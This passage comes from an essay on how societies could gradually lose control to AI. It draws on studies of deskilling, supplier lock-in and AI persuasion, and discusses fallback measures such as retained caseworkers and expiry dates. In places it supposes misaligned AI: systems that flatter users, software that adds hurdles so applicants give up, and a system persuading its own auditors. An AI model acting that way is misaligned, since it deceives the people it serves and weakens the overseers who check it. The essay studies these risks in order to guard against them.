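Clarke looked for cases of a group losing control of its future in this way, and thought the colonisation of New Zealand was a fairly close match. In 1769 the Māori were the only people living there. Many of their early dealings with the British were peaceful and made the Māori richer. Each tribe had good reason to trade land for guns, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. About 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, knowing that it would bring more settlers. Once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought the Māori. By 1872 the British had a large say in the country's future.

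The comparison fits the early stages of delegation well. Each chief made a sensible choice given what the others were doing, the first results were good, and the harm became clear only after the balance of power had changed. The treaty also shows that people can hold formal authority without real authority. Its Māori text promised the chiefs continued authority over their lands, but this did not stop the confiscations.

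The comparison fits less well in other ways. The British had their own government, army and aims before any chief traded with them, whereas a police force chooses its software, and a legislature can cut off the money. No single authority could make every tribe stop trading, but a national government can set one rule for all its police forces. The loss was also partly reversed. Since 1985 a tribunal has been able to examine Māori claims going back to 1840, and governments have returned some land and paid compensation. That took more than a century and depended on the agreement of the settlers' descendants.

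Clarke thinks such precedents are far from decisive. He also leaves open how bad lock-in would be, from slow extinction to lives much better than today's but worse than they could have been.

### When a state no longer needs its citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control even if no single AI system disobeys. Governments serve their citizens partly because of elections, but also because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. A government that mistreats people too badly loses revenue and cooperation, and its soldiers and police may refuse to protect it. If AI does most of the work, governments will need people less, and citizens will have to rely more on elections to protect them.

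Invented figures can illustrate the effect on taxes. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on what people earn and spend. A harsh policing policy would save $1 billion but would drive some people to emigrate or work less, reducing that $80 billion by 5 per cent. The government would lose $4 billion in revenue, so it would reject the policy even if it cared only about money. If AI companies came to pay $90 billion of the $100 billion, people would pay only $10 billion. The same 5 per cent reduction would then lose the government $500 million, which is less than the policy saves.

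Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue. These states can buy the loyalty of elites and the army and give less attention to everyone else. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Its example suggests that strong institutions can survive a large source of outside income if they are in place before the money arrives, though it is only a partial test because Norway still needs workers and taxpayers.

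The paper also argues that taxing AI companies to support everyone, an obvious remedy if people lose their jobs to AI, could backfire. People would then depend on the state for their income, and the state would no longer need their taxes. A benefits office in such a country would have far more power over its claimants than any has today, and software might be making its decisions.

In August 2025 Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, published his objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence but doubts that presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose theirs if AI systems did what they were told, because there are few such people, truthful AI advisers would warn them, and they would have strong reasons to cooperate. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than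 extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, since human officials are often selfish and incompetent.

Jan Kulveit replied that holding a formal position doesn't guarantee real power. Britain collects its taxes in the name of the king, who once had a large say in how to spend them and now has almost none. An AI system working for a government department may likewise serve the department's interests and leave the minister to approve whatever it proposes. Another commenter objected that the British kings' loss of power looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after they tried to overrule Parliament.

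Davidson also expects people to be able to deal with a gradual problem as it appears, with better information than they have now. One of the paper's authors answered that people may see the problem and still accept it, for example by choosing a century of wealth and power even if their AI systems take over afterwards. Rivals who make that choice put pressure on everyone else to do the same. Clarke points out that warnings may come too late if change is fast, and that people may ignore them if change is slow.

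Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the argument and found it "more convincing than I expected". In that version AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power, and people prefer systems that flatter them to ones that tell the truth. Even on his preferred reading, state agencies remain a concern, because a small group that kept control of automated police and benefits offices might not want to give power back to the public. The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress as an assumption they share. If progress stalled while governments still needed most of their taxpayers, the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe would remain.

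### Do people lose skills when they work with AI?

Dependence on AI is easier to test than predictions about the future of the state, and most of the evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning (Sánchez, 2026), describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies to look for growths that can turn into cancer. After their clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths, the doctors found growths in fewer of the patients they examined without it. The share fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

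*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains why other doctors dispute this result. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths they have, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of growths found per examination also did not fall significantly, as it probably would have if the doctors had lost skill.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

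| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. But the trial had only six experienced doctors, and their detection rate could have fallen to about 23 per cent within the margin of error. Most of the doctors also used the AI for only about 100 examinations, which is little evidence of what happens after ten years.

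There is less evidence from office work. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters who use generative AI, some junior recruiters feared that they could no longer do parts of their job without it. Judging applicants from their documents is closer to benefits work than performing a colonoscopy is, but the study did not measure whether the recruiters had lost any skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) measured performance in an experiment with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and how much reasoning they had kept doing themselves mattered more than how often they had asked.

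*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes lost skill as the easiest to repair of the harms it discusses, at least in principle, because people can go back to practising. An officer who used to plan patrols can regain the skill this way, but a recruit who never learned has no skill to regain, and after 20 years most of the force would be in that position.

### Contracts that are hard to leave

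An agency can also depend on a supplier. British police, fire and ambulance services talk to one another over a radio network called Airwave, which the government planned to replace by the end of 2019. The replacement was still not ready in 2025, and the services could not stop using Airwave while they waited. In 2023 the competition regulator found that Airwave's owner, Motorola, could charge about £200 million a year more than it could in a competitive market, and capped the price.

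A supplier can keep its position even after a disaster. The Post Office was still paying Fujitsu to run Horizon in 2025, more than five years after the subpostmasters won in the High Court. The Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months after it cancelled the company's contracts. The software in these cases did not resist removal. An agency that wanted to remove a misaligned system would have the same difficulties and might have to leave the system running while resolving them.

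Other withdrawals have been easier. Chicago's police used microphones and software called ShotSpotter to detect gunfire. In February 2024 the mayor announced that the city would stop using it, but only after an extension to September that reportedly cost $8.6 million. The police could still learn of shootings from emergency calls. In August 2020 Britain's Home Office dropped a tool that graded visa applicants partly by nationality, after campaigners took the department to court. Officials had still been deciding each application themselves, so they could continue without the grades.

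The largest costs have come from the harm a system did while it was running. Most of Robodebt's cost to Australia was refunds, cancelled debts and compensation, which grew the longer the scheme lasted. A government that expects such a bill has a reason to delay admitting that something is wrong.

### Can AI change what voters think?

Public anger has forced governments to drop harmful systems, so a state would find it harder to take power back from AI if AI could talk people out of being angry. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people to test how persuasive AI is, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system, and rated their agreement again.

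The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the subjects, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did, and AI moved them 4.6 points further still. The debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

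AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people's opinions moved. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. An agency could therefore defend a failing system with a chatbot that answered each complaint with many favourable figures.

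AI also changed what people did. In the last experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again after 5 to 10 months, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. One conversation would do little to protect an agency at an election a year later. A government assistant that people consulted every week would have many more chances to persuade them, but the experiments did not test repeated conversations. They also relied on paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes on the discussion, and few voters would give a benefits office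 that much attention.

Campaigners can also use persuasive AI. It could help a small group of claimants answer a ministry with a large press office, if they have access to good models and the developers allow those models to argue the claimants' side. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that a misaligned system could persuade its auditors. An auditor has more time and better evidence than a voter, but she may spend months working with the system, which would give it more opportunities to persuade her.

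### Keeping a way back

The most direct protection against dependency is to keep some people doing the work. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models this choice for an employer whose AI outperforms its staff. Giving work to a person lowers output today but builds the skill the employer will need if the AI fails.

The benefits office from the earlier example shows what this might cost. It has 100,000 cases a year and saves $39 on each one it gives to software. Suppose a caseworker can handle 1,000 cases and train one newcomer each year, and that newcomers can then train others.

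| Caseworkers kept | Cases they decide | Savings given up each year | Years to rebuild a staff of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0 | Nobody is left to train newcomers |
| 10 | 10,000 | $390,000 | 4 |
| 25 | 25,000 | $975,000 | 2 |
| 50 | 50,000 | $1.95 million | 1 |

Keeping ten caseworkers costs a tenth of the savings, and the office would still need four years to recover. Keeping 25 costs a quarter of the savings and would cut the recovery to two years.

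These caseworkers can also help check the software if the office assigns them cases at random. The office could compare the share of applicants who give up in each group, to catch software that asks for extra documents so that people give up. Even if staff handled only 10,000 cases, the difference between 5 per cent giving up with staff and 6 per cent with the software would be too large to put down to chance. An outside body should make the comparison, and the office should decide beforehand what result would make it stop using the software. Otherwise, managers who want to keep the savings could dispute the figures for years.

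A contract can make it cheaper for an agency to leave a supplier. It could require the supplier to hand over all records in a form that other software can read, and to keep the service running at a fixed price while the agency replaces it. The agency is best able to insist on these terms before it signs, when it can still choose another supplier.

Expiry dates make bureaucratic inertia work against the software, because it stops unless somebody acts to renew it. They don't guarantee that it will stop, though. The US Congress gave an expiry date to Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, and then renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Legislators did have to debate the law at each deadline, and they added some restrictions. An expiry date can also end a safeguard, as happened when Maryland let its law on reporting police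 raids lapse.

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more reason people have to get around it. The 25 caseworkers' jobs would be hard to defend, because each year that the software appeared to work well, the finance ministry could point to the $1 million spent on people doing work that a machine could do for $25,000.
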